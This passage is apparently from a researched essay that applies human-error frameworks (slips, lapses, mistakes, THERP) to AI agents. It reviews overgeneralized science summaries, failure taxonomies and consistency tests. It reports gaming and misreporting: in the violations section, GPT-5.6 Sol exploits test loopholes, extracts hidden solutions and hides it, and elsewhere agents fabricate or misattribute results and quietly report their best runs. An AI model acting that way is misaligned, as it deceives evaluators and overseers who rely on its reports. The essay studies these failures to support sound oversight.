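| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made overgeneralization more common in every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, much as people told not to think of something think of it more, but they haven't tested this. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76 percent lower with the randomness setting at zero than at the more usual 0.7. The models rarely made conclusions too narrow. After the plain request, LLaMA 3.3 broadened the conclusions of 71 abstracts and narrowed those of 2.

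For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by three of the models with summaries that experts had already written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized. The models' odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times the experts'. This is often read as "five times as likely", which slightly overstates the result, because a ratio of odds exceeds the ratio of the underlying shares when the outcome is common. LLaMA 3.3 had an odds ratio of 39 relative to the original abstracts, but on the medical abstracts its share of generalized conclusions was only about four and a half times theirs. The experts were also writing for other experts, and a university press office might have overgeneralized more often.

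Some of the broader sentences are harmless. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats of a certain kind, and a model wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. If the trial was sound, the model's version tells coffee drinkers what they want to know. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that what counts as a mistake depends on the purpose of the summary. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can be justified, but they didn't judge whether these were. They compared the summaries with the original texts, so their percentages measure how often models go beyond a source, not necessarily how often they go beyond the evidence.

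A trial of the drug dulaglutide found that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. When summarizing the trial's conclusion, LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, although the conclusion did not mention safety.

These models are now old, and the evidence on newer ones is indirect. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5 frequently overstated the strength of medical evidence. When asked whether an operation on the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy, it answered "yes" instead of "no evidence", even though it acknowledged that there were no randomized trials. Evidence pointing the other way comes from *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human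 experts*, which compares 300-word summaries by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 with experts' summaries of a consensus on knee rehabilitation. Such a consensus is already largely recommendations, so a model has less chance to turn a finding into advice. Neither study repeats the 2025 coding on newer models, so the percentages from that coding shouldn't be applied to them.

### Two rejected papers

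An agent that writes up its own experiment has no source text whose wording it can follow. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing time for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as if they were conference submissions and rejected both.

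For one question, the agent had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data and lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from old. The alarm had to use the model's internal workings. The agent tried a handful of internal signals, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" and a "proof by example" fallacy, and gave it 1 out of 6. He also found that the alarm the agent proposed instead, which used only the model's predictions, was close to earlier work. That alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones (guessing scores 0.5).

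The other question was whether a model's personality traits can be measured and controlled through changes to its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. David Africa gave this paper 2 out of 6. The agent picked five traits by hand, and its results did not extend to the five it added. It trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which is close to circular. Africa also complained that the prose was so "dense and heavily hedged" that he could hardly tell what the agent had done. He objected mostly to the work's design and usefulness, so Nguyen's review is the only clear case of a reviewer rejecting a paper for an unsupported generalization.

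In that case, a second copy of the model, which the agent used as a reviewer, had warned that failures with six hand-designed statistics don't show that there is no advantage. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents generally responded to such criticism by narrowing claims and adding caveats. Nguyen praised the paper's honesty about its limitations, some of which he thought it overstated, but the sweeping negative claim was still among its main contributions. Caveats elsewhere in a paper don't narrow a claim like that, and hedging the claim itself may not either, since "the method may make language models more truthful" is still about language models in general.

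Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more attractive. The agents started with more marketable claims and gave them up when experiments failed. They may have overstated their negative conclusions partly because they had to submit a paper and couldn't report that the question remained open. Another run on the table-data question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, also relied on experiments too small to settle much. We can't tell from this study how common these problems are, because it covered only two questions and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers.

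Another model, Claude Fable 5, showed the same tendency when the researchers asked it to improve the agents' software after some pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single case.

### Overclaiming during and after a run

Agents also act on conclusions they draw while working. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examines records of earlier agent runs, including attempts to train a small language model faster and to improve hardware designs. Of the results that agents read as improvements, only 16 percent in the first task and 29 percent in the second had beaten the run's best result so far. Later experiments built on 91 and 52 percent of these supposed improvements. Some agents may have been comparing their results with something else, such as the original starting point. Even so, a change that an agent wrongly believes is helpful becomes part of everything that follows, and the final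 write-up may describe it as a finding.

In *Position* (2026), agents looked for a timing measurement that could tell particles apart across a full range of test conditions. Only three of the 15 agents found one, and their instructions had named the candidates. Two others proposed a measurement that worked less well in part of the range and limited their conclusions accordingly. Four defended their measurements with physical explanations that their own data contradicted. Care at one step evidently doesn't guarantee care at the next, since one agent correctly rejected a false belief that the researchers had planted in its instructions, then made three claims that its own tables refuted.

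Selective reporting has a similar effect. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier case study in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Once the investigator removed the selection that the task's rules did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained. Readers would have mistaken the reported scores, though real, for the method's typical performance.

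Alfaqeeh and colleagues' own audit covers papers that agents wrote on open research problems. An automated judge had passed only 21 of 135 for integrity. The researchers labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. This misattribution differs from overgeneralization because the number itself is wrong for its sentence. It can still lead to a conclusion broader than the evidence allows, for example when an agent reports a score from an easy test as if it came from a hard one.

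An older audit, *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), found that its system's papers reported plausible findings that weren't evident from their figures. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to prevent such errors by fixing in advance which comparisons and files each claim needs. They count a claim as having drifted if it doesn't match the sources, code or experiments cited for it. They found that 3.6 to 16.7 percent of their system's claims had drifted, a lower share than for three other systems in every comparison. The result is encouraging, although the developers audited their own system and drift includes errors other than overly broad claims.

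### Why confidence scores miss it

Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches its success rate, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. Discrimination means that its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

A model can be well calibrated without discriminating between its right and wrong answers, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose two agents each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The first states 80 percent confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the 20 errors. The second states 99 percent confidence for every right answer and 95 percent for every wrong one. It discriminates perfectly, since sorting by confidence puts all the errors at the bottom, but it is badly calibrated, because all the answers it gave with 95 percent confidence are wrong.

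An agent with both properties could still write the sentence about language models. Suppose it is 95 percent confident that the rate of false answers fell from 26 to 22 percent on the test questions, and a grader checks the logs and marks the figure correct. The agent's confidence was appropriate, but that assessment didn't cover the broader sentence. Checks on the numbers have the same limitation. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that matches reported numbers to the experiments they came from, and human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 matches it certified. Its developers point out that certification shows that the files support a number but doesn't show that the underlying science is sound.

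Grading the broad sentence, "the method makes language models more truthful", would require tests on other models and other questions, which nobody has run. Even with those results, the grader would need to decide what the sentence means. Peters and Chin-Yee note that "children like sweets" may refer to some, most or all children. Similarly, if the method worked on six models out of ten, one grader might accept the broad sentence and another might not.

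The researcher could instead ask the agent for a prediction that one more experiment would settle, such as the probability that the method would cut false answers by at least two percentage points on a model from another developer. With enough of these predictions, the researcher could use calibration and discrimination to assess the agent's generalizations as well as its measurements.

### Scientists generalize too

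Researchers who study language models often generalize in the same way as the agent. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined abstracts of papers that test particular models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They estimate that 52.5 percent state their conclusions about "AI" as a category. The odds of this rose by 23 percent with each year of publication, before correction for classification errors. A study of one small model with its reasoning mode switched off can reach readers as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Gringras and Salahshoor don't accuse the researchers of bad faith, and they didn't test whether the broad conclusions were false.

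Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion, compared with 88 of the 100 from multidisciplinary journals. Models learn to write about science partly from texts like these, so Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the models picked up this tendency from people.

Imitation can't be the whole explanation, since several models generalized well beyond the texts they were given. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may also interpret generic sentences more broadly than the writers intended. In that study, models also rated scientific conclusions higher than laypeople and experts did.

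Models may be changing how scientists write. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8 percent less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The drop is consistent with models removing caution from the drafts they edit, but the comparison can't prove that they do. Stronger wording does tend to accompany overstatement; in *RIGOURATE* (2026), the more overstated claims contained more words such as "will" and "fully".

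### A mistake without a table entry

In Reason's scheme, the sentence about language models is a mistake, because the agent wrote what it meant to write but had drawn a wrong inference. The error looks most like the misapplication of a good rule, since generalizing from a sample is sound when the sample represents the population, and one model does not represent all language models. The agent that took a few failed signals as proof that none could work applied a bad rule. Reason's idea that people fall back on familiar responses fits overly broad conclusions better than it fits confabulation, because a broad sentence in the present tense is a familiar way to end an abstract.

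THERP's tables have no entry for overly broad conclusions. They cover actions with a defined correct outcome, such as reading a meter, where an analyst can compare the recorded value with the actual reading. The experiment doesn't define how broad a conclusion can be, so an analyst can't say when one is too broad. It's also unclear whether to count each sentence, each conclusion or each paper as an opportunity for error.

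The handbook's closest match to this error is its time-based diagnosis model. But a diagnosis also has a correct answer, and more time might not have helped the agents in the two rejected projects. Both projects finished with over half of their model budget unspent, and Kirgis and colleagues expect extra time would have produced a longer paper with the same central limitations.

Peters and Chin-Yee obtained error rates by supplying the missing limit themselves. They took the source text as the limit and each summary as one opportunity for error, so their coders could agree on what to count. The researcher can do something similar by requiring every conclusion to name the model, the set of questions and the comparison behind it. Leaving one of these out would then be an omission from a written procedure, which THERP does cover, and a reader could spot it without repeating the experiment. Someone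 who knows the subject would still have to judge whether the evidence justifies a conclusion that has all its qualifiers.

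## Whether agent errors can be sorted as slips, lapses and mistakes

Calling an overly broad conclusion a mistake assumes that the agent wrote what it meant to write. That assumption is safe in the imaginary experiment, because whoever invents the agent also decides what it meant. In a real run, a researcher can infer what the agent meant only from the files, the commands and whatever the agent wrote along the way.

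Reason's categories depend on comparing a plan with an action. Agents often write down a plan before they act, and that record may be enough to sort their errors. If an agent plans in its notes to use 500 questions but writes a script that uses 50, the error is a slip. If it plans to use an unsuitable statistical test and the script runs that test, the error is a mistake. A researcher could sort errors this way without deciding whether a language model has intentions in the human sense.

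Using an agent's written plan to sort its errors as slips, lapses and mistakes works only if the plan produced the action, an observer can find the plan, and different observers classify the error the same way.

### Whether the written plan produces the action

An agent's context contains its plan, the instruction, the results of its commands and its earlier scripts, and any of the others may affect the next step more than the plan does. Qwen 3 Coder, for example, acknowledged a user's answer about where some files were, then searched for them anyway.

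When a person writes 500 in their notes but types 50, we assume they still meant to type 500, and we call the error a slip. When an agent does the same, its log may not show whether the error was a slip or a lapse. The agent may have been following its notes when it produced the wrong number, which would be a slip. But it may have copied the number from a short trial script it wrote an hour earlier. In that case it had lost track of the plan before it acted, which is closer to a lapse.

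*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) has a category for failures in which the execution departs from the plan. It covers 17 of the 397 failures from research papers and 12 of the 1,196 from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. Together these are less than 2 percent of the total. This share doesn't measure how often agents depart from their plans, because the collection contains only failures. Each failure also gets a single type, so a departure from the plan may be recorded as something else. Li and colleagues warn that public fault reports reveal problems of execution more readily than an agent's internal decisions.

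Agents allow a test that would be impossible with a person. The researcher could save the context from just before the agent wrote the script, change 500 to 400 in the notes, and let the agent continue from there several times. If most of the new scripts use 400, the notes determine the number. If they still use 500, the number comes from somewhere else, perhaps the original instruction. The test takes several extra runs for each error, so it is better suited to investigating an important failure than to routine supervision.

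### What finished work reveals about its author

Researchers who study spreadsheet errors have long had the same difficulty with human work. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) points out that nearly all of them examine finished spreadsheets. A wrong number in a cell could mean that the person misunderstood the requirements, forgot a figure or hit the wrong key. Failures of planning and memory happen away from the spreadsheet and leave few traces in it, so the paper recommends examining the requirements and the design as well.

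Panko's own figures show how much the classification depends on a guess about the cause. When 82 people each built a forecast of a company's income, 41 percent of their errors looked mechanical, such as typing a wrong number or pointing to a wrong cell. Panko split these into slips (19 percent of all errors) and lapses (22 percent). Many of the lapses occurred when people read a series of labor and material costs for two years, which seemed to overload their memory. That explanation is plausible, but the wrong numbers would look the same if people had mistyped them.

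In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko (2008) adds that Norman and Reason designed their categories to explain thinking and execution, so they suit the observation of people at work. Anyone who wants to apply them to finished files should first test whether they work there. Panko is more doubtful about Rasmussen's levels. These came from a study of experienced electricians, and an observer normally has to hear people think aloud to know whether they are applying a rule or reasoning from general knowledge.

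The errors left in finished work are also a misleading sample of the errors made. In a 1984 study by Allwood that Panko describes, students made 327 errors while solving mathematical problems. About 60 percent were errors of execution, such as a wrong calculation, but the students caught 83 percent of these. Skipped steps were only 9 percent of the errors, and the students caught none of them. Execution errors and skipped steps each made up 29 percent of the errors remaining in the finished solutions. An examiner who saw only those solutions would have thought the two equally common, although the students had made over six times as many execution errors.

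An agent's log is better evidence than a spreadsheet because it can preserve errors that the agent later corrected. It is closer to a recording of someone thinking aloud, although parts may be missing. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the model's raw chain of thought, which is the working text the model produces before an answer. Ordinary users of such models don't get this text in full. Even with the full text, an observer has to decide which parts affected the action.

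The observer must also decide what counts as the plan. Panko cites research on writing, which observed that people choosing a word must also keep in mind the sentence, the paragraph and the whole document. People building spreadsheets similarly have to think about the cell, the calculation and the whole spreadsheet model. In the imaginary experiment, choosing a statistical test is one step in carrying out the plan to compare two models, but it is also the plan for the script that follows. Observers may therefore disagree about whether an error lies in the plan or in its execution.

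### Taxonomies of agent failure

Observers can agree closely on how to classify errors if the work is simple enough. Panko and Halverson independently sorted 209 spreadsheet errors into mechanical errors, errors of logic and omissions. They disagreed about only one error, which three participants had made by adding expenses to revenue instead of subtracting them. One researcher took it for faulty logic and the other for a mechanical error. They couldn't tell from the file which it was, because misunderstanding income and picking the wrong sign produce the same formula. The two researchers had also devised the categories themselves, which probably helped them agree.

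Researchers usually measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people give the same label in 80 percent of cases and chance alone would produce 40 percent agreement, kappa is 0.67. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) apply something close to the division between planning and execution. Their benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam*, consists of long professional tasks that they developed with more than 250 experts from industry. They classified the failures of Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, running Claude Opus 4.7. It passed 13.2 percent of about 150 public tasks, which leaves roughly 130 failures, some of them timeouts that the analysis excludes. OpenAI's Codex wrote a report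 on each failed task, and GPT-4o then sorted the reports:

| Category | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 47% | Wrong strategy (30%), incomplete or abandoned work (17%) |
| Understanding | 31% | Gaps in specialist knowledge (25%), fabricated data or results (6%) |
| Execution | 22% | Wrong output format (10%), programming errors (8%), failures in using graphical programs (4%) |

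The scheme has a fourth category, infrastructure, for outside constraints such as timeouts. Its definitions place failures with graphical programs in this category, but the published shares include them under execution.

Errors of approach and understanding cannot simply be equated with mistakes, or errors of execution with slips. "Wrong strategy" includes both choosing an unsuitable method and violating an explicit constraint of the task, so it can contain mistakes, lapses and deliberate violations. Fabricated results count as failures of understanding, although an agent can understand a task and still invent a number. GPT-4o's instructions also assign an error to specialist knowledge if an expert would have avoided it, but an expert would avoid most wrong strategies too. A second labeler might have shown how firm these boundaries are, but the procedure doesn't include one. To limit costs,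 Codex also worked from an interaction log and other records instead of the full transcript, though the transcript might have contained more evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

In one of the benchmark's radiology tasks, the agent had to inspect nine chest X-rays and decide, for each one, which of two readers had marked the abnormality better. It examined only a few of the images in detail and decided the rest from coordinates and rules of thumb. This would be a lapse if the agent lost track of the requirement, a mistake if it judged that its shortcut was good enough, or a violation if it knew that the shortcut broke the instruction, but the answer file is the same in each case.

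Li and colleagues instead classify each failure by who or what was responsible, which of 65 types it was, the stage at which it occurred, and which of the agent's abilities it involved. One person labeled the full collection, a language model (DeepSeek-V3.1) reviewed the labels, and a second person independently labeled 150 of the GitHub failures and 80 from papers. In early trials, agreement between labelers (kappa) was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because they interpreted borderline cases differently. It reached a respectable 0.61 to 0.79 only after the researchers developed a detailed codebook with refined definitions and boundary rules.

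On the type of failure on GitHub, DeepSeek agreed with the first labeler more than the second person did (0.81 versus 0.65). But software, including a language model, had already suggested candidate labels, which may explain some of DeepSeek's agreement, and Li and colleagues treat that agreement only as supporting evidence.

The split between planning and execution failures depends heavily on where the failures come from. Of the GitHub failures, 77 percent occurred during execution and 6 percent during planning. For failures from papers, the figures were 31 and 25 percent. One of the labeling rules may add to the difference. Labelers assign an error to the stage that introduced it if the evidence identifies that stage, and otherwise to the stage where the error first becomes visible. A bad plan that nobody recorded therefore counts as an execution failure. A supervisor cannot determine how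 often agents plan badly from these shares or from those in *Agents' Last Exam*.

MAST, an earlier taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, lists 14 ways in which teams of language models fail. These include faults in the system's specification or design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the work or stop at the right time. The categories describe where the team's work broke down and don't require a judgment about whether an error was a slip or a mistake. Li and colleagues compared the two taxonomies on 50 GitHub failures. They judged that MAST had no category for 39 of them when they inspected each failure individually, and for 33 when they relied on a general mapping between the two sets of categories. The two methods gave the same answer for only 36 of the 50, so even deciding whether a category covers a failure can be hard.

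*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies Reason's terms to robot failures. The researchers divided 326 people among eleven videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. In the slip, the closed gripper pushes the bottle instead of grasping it. In the lapse, the arm moves toward the bottle and freezes for 15 seconds. In the mistakes, it throws away a reusable thermos or a stapler, or puts a marker in a mug. People controlled the arm remotely, so the researchers knew which failure they had staged.

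Even so, 42 percent of those who watched the arm throw away the thermos said that it had successfully thrown away the bottle. To identify slips, the researchers also asked whether the robot had difficulty physically moving the bottle, and 29 percent of all viewers gave an answer that didn't match the video. The study's lapse also differs from Reason's, because an arm can freeze without any failure of memory. The researchers had in effect replaced that failure with something a viewer can see.

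| Study | Cases | Who labeled them | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Failures on about 150 tasks | Codex and GPT-4o | No second labeler |
| Li and colleagues, GitHub | 1,196 failures | One person, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as reviewer | Kappa of 0.65 to 0.71 between two people |
| Li and colleagues, papers | 397 failures | One person, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as reviewer | Kappa of 0.61 to 0.79 between two people |
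| Violette and colleagues | Staged videos, 326 viewers | The viewers | 94% matched the researchers on success, 71% on the slip question |

The viewers also bet money on whether the robot would succeed next time. On a scale from −5 to 5, their confidence in it fell by an average of 3.4 points after the slip but rose by 0.2 after the thermos failure. The statistical evidence for a difference between the failures was weak, and people may react differently to a written report than to a robot. Still, if supervisors of agents react the same way, they will lose trust in an agent that visibly fumbles but keep trusting one that smoothly performs the wrong task.

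### Violations and cheating

Bell and Swain leave sabotage out of their analysis, so THERP's probabilities apply only to well-meaning workers. Panko likewise separates blameless errors from violations, and he adds two kinds of misconduct familiar to research reviewers: puffery, in which a person chooses questionable assumptions to make a result look better, and fraud.

Some agent behavior is a clear candidate for this category. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited faults in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions while METR was testing it on programming tasks. It then tried to hide what it had done. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication,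 but they are unlikely to have made the finding look worse for OpenAI.

An agent that uses a hidden solution because it takes "make the tests pass" as its whole task has misread the specification, which in Reason's terms is a mistake rather than a violation. Hiding the shortcut is stronger evidence of a violation than taking it, because an agent that considered the shortcut legitimate would have no evident reason to hide it.

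Concealment still doesn't prove an intention to do harm. In Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, the consultant Dominic Furniss recalls intensive care nurses who sometimes gave urgent medication without a prescription when no doctor was available. The nurses knew this broke the hospital's rules and were uncomfortable about telling management, which they expected to forbid the practice. They hid the violations, but they believed they were acting in the patient's interest. Similarly, an agent's concealment is better evidence that it registered a rule than of its reason for breaking the rule.

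### One evaluation, three time horizons

How researchers label cheating determines whether it counts as an error. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task, succeeds honestly in 50, fails honestly in 30 and cheats in 20. Its failure rate is 50 percent if cheating counts as failure, 37.5 percent if researchers discard those runs, and 30 percent if cheating counts as success.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows a much larger effect. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR then estimated the model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. R&D World reports the results under three rules:

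| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| METR discards the attempts | 71 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three describe the same model on the same tasks. A time horizon is especially sensitive to the rule because it is the task length at which the success rate falls to one half. If most attempts at the longest tasks count as successes, that length is longer than any task the model attempted. Discarding the attempts didn't solve the problem, because it removed the data for several of the long tasks. The resulting estimate of 71 hours has a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

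For someone who wants to delegate work, METR's usual rule makes the most sense. A stolen solution is outside the accepted limits of a programming test, so it is an error by Swain and Guttmann's definition. But the rule doesn't distinguish an agent that can't do a task from one that could have done it but cheated. A supervisor might give the first agent an easier task, whereas the second needs a test environment without the loophole. A table with separate counts for honest success, honest failure and cheating would let readers apply whichever rule suits their purpose. It would still miss any cheating that METR didn't detect, which counts as success under all three rules, so even 11.3 hours may be too high.

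### Sorting errors without knowing the intention

Panko proposes that categories of error should differ in how often the errors occur, how often people detect them, or what people should do about them. A distinction that makes none of these differences needs some other justification. By this standard, a supervisor who checks an agent's work can usually ignore the difference between slips and lapses, because comparing the script with the instruction reveals both a mistyped 50 and a forgotten exclusion.

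Panko puts slips and lapses in one category when he compares detection rates for spreadsheet errors. People find roughly 85 to 99 percent of slips and lapses, 40 to 60 percent of wrong formulas, and almost none of the errors in the overall model, such as a misunderstood requirement. The figures are rough and concern people, but they support keeping a division that doesn't depend on intention. This division separates outputs that contradict something in the record, such as the instruction, the agent's notes or a log file, from outputs that agree with the whole record but are still wrong. Even a simple program can look for contradictions, while finding the other errors requires a reader who knows the subject.

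The cause matters more to someone who wants to prevent the next error. A reminder just before the scoring script might help an agent that loses instructions, but probably not one that mistypes numbers. The researcher could add the reminder to half the runs and compare the error rates, which would be more informative than judging what the agent had in mind.

Observers can also ask whether the fault lay with the agent or its surroundings. Of the four judgments that Li and colleagues' labelers made, this one produced the highest agreement in both samples, with a kappa of 0.71 for GitHub and 0.79 for papers. The location of the fault also affects where programmers make the repair. In the largest group of GitHub failures, those in which the agent was using tools or running code, 61 percent had an outside cause, such as an unavailable service. Li and colleagues inspected 50 of these failures and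 found a visible repair for 17. Ten of the 17 had outside causes, and programmers fixed all ten outside the agent. The other seven were agent failures, and programmers fixed four of them in the agent itself. The numbers are small, but anyone who blamed the agent for every failed command would clearly look for some repairs in the wrong place.

People can also identify a broken rule without knowing the motive, provided that someone wrote the rule down. Panko notes that violations in spreadsheet work require an organization with policies to violate. The researcher in the imaginary experiment can't tell whether the 21.8 percent for the crashed third run was a confabulation or a lie. But if the instructions require a log file for every rate, a rate without one breaks a written rule, and two people who read the same logs should be able to agree that it does.

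## Whether a type of task has a stable error rate

If two people can agree that an agent broke a written rule, a researcher can count the breaches and divide by the number of opportunities. Suppose the agent in the imaginary experiment reports 60 rates over several projects, and 3 of them have no log file. Its error rate is 5 percent. THERP uses such figures to predict future errors. It assumes that similar tasks share a nominal rate and that known conditions change that rate by known amounts. The researcher would have to assume the same to expect 5 percent in the next experiment, with a reworded instruction, or from next month's model.

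### Errors without a familiar pattern

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that human errors follow a pattern, and that our safeguards suit that pattern. Casinos, for example, rotate their dealers because dealers who do the same task for too long make mistakes, and hospital staff count surgical instruments so that none is left inside the patient. People tend to err at the edge of their knowledge, someone who makes one calculus mistake usually makes others, and tiredness or distraction makes mistakes more likely. Someone who is bad at calculus will also often answer "I don't know". Model errors, according to the essay, come at seemingly random times and in every subject. A model may be as likely to get a calculus problem wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats, and it sounds equally confident in both cases.

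If errors had the same probability everywhere, a nominal rate would be easy to find, because one figure would cover all tasks. Supervision would be difficult, though, because a researcher who couldn't tell risky steps from safe ones would have to check them all equally.

Schneier and Sanders give examples but no measurements, and model errors have more of a pattern than their essay suggests. Models make fewer errors about national capitals than about facts that few texts mention, and some models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, often respond that they don't know the answer.

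A common reply is that people have high error rates too, even on simple tasks. The THERP handbook estimates that trained operators misread a graph 1 time in 100. Panko has compiled dozens of studies of simple tasks, and one estimate of the error rate for multiplying five-digit numbers is about 1.5 percent. This is a fair answer to anyone who compares models with an ideal worker, but it doesn't answer Schneier and Sanders, who say that model errors differ from human ones in their strangeness rather than their frequency or severity. A better reply is their own point that people share some of this strangeness. The wording of a survey question can drastically change people's answers, much as the wording of a prompt changes a model's.

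### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Testing whether an error rate is stable requires giving a model the same task more than once. Rabanser and colleagues gave each task five times to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known faults and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. The researchers set randomness to zero in the models that allow it, so any remaining variation in those models came from causes such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is. Reasoning models don't offer this setting and ran with their defaults.

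They then changed the conditions one at a time. GPT-4o reworded each instruction in five ways, for example with typos and abbreviations. Test software made some tool calls fail or changed date formats and the names of data fields. The agents also rated their confidence in each finished task from 0 to 100.

| Property | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs under the same conditions | Low for all models, and often no worse for small ones |
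| Wording | Success with original and reworded instructions | Large differences between models, with modest gains in the newest |
| Tool failures | Success with and without injected faults | Most models near the maximum score |
| Changed formats | Success with original and changed formats | Most models near the maximum score |
| Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate | Noticeably better in recent models, especially Claude |
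| Discrimination | Confidence in successes and in failures | Generally better on τ-bench, but no better on GAIA and sometimes worse |

Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models are sometimes less consistent because they have more ways to solve a task. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier reported in *New Paper* that outcome consistency was between 30 and 75 percent for 14 models. They have since acknowledged a mistake in the draft's formula for outcome consistency, so that range is best left aside.

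The test's design may partly explain the surprising result that rewording an instruction does more harm than a failing tool. The test software introduces a fault in 20 percent of tool calls, then retries up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 percent chance of recovery. In the published pseudocode, these retries happen before the agent receives a result, so only about 2 percent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would end in a failure that reaches the agent.

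The paraphrases also have weaknesses. For example, one sample question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a paraphrase of it names Paris directly, which makes it easier.

### One error rate, two different agents

Rabanser and colleagues calculate consistency from p, the share of runs in which an agent solves a given task:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

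With five runs, a task can contribute only three different values:

| Successes in five runs | p | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.04 |

An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest has a p of 1 or 0 on every task, so it scores 1. An agent that solves every task half the time has a p of 0.5 throughout, so it scores 0, although in an actual test with five runs it would score about 0.2 because chance alone produces some lopsided results. Both agents have an error rate of 50 percent. The score doesn't measure quality, since an agent that fails every task also scores 1.

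If an agent solves every task half the time, 50 percent is a nominal error rate in THERP's sense. The rate is the same for every task, so the researcher gains nothing by choosing tasks carefully. Retrying a failed task helps if someone can recognize a success. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks also fails 50 percent overall, but its error rate on each task is either 0 or 100 percent. Retrying is then useless, though the researcher can learn which tasks not to give the agent.

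On METR's tasks, agents look more like the one that always fails the same half of its tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. This is compatible with the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found, because METR's tasks vary enormously in length, so many of them are probably far too easy or far too hard for a given model.

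THERP's uncertainty bounds allow for some variation in error rate within a type of task. But if a type mixes tasks that an agent always solves with tasks it never solves, the error rates range from 0 to 1 and the analyst needs narrower types. THERP treats tasks as similar if a person does similar things in them, but nobody has shown that such tasks are also similarly hard for a model.

### What takes the place of stress and fatigue

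Long tasks may raise a model's error rate, much as fatigue raises a person's. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. Accuracy per step still fell as the number of steps grew, partly because errors already in the context made further errors more likely. Larger models had the same weakness, but letting a model reason before it answered reduced it. Starting a new session with an empty context might help in the way that relieving a tired card dealer does.

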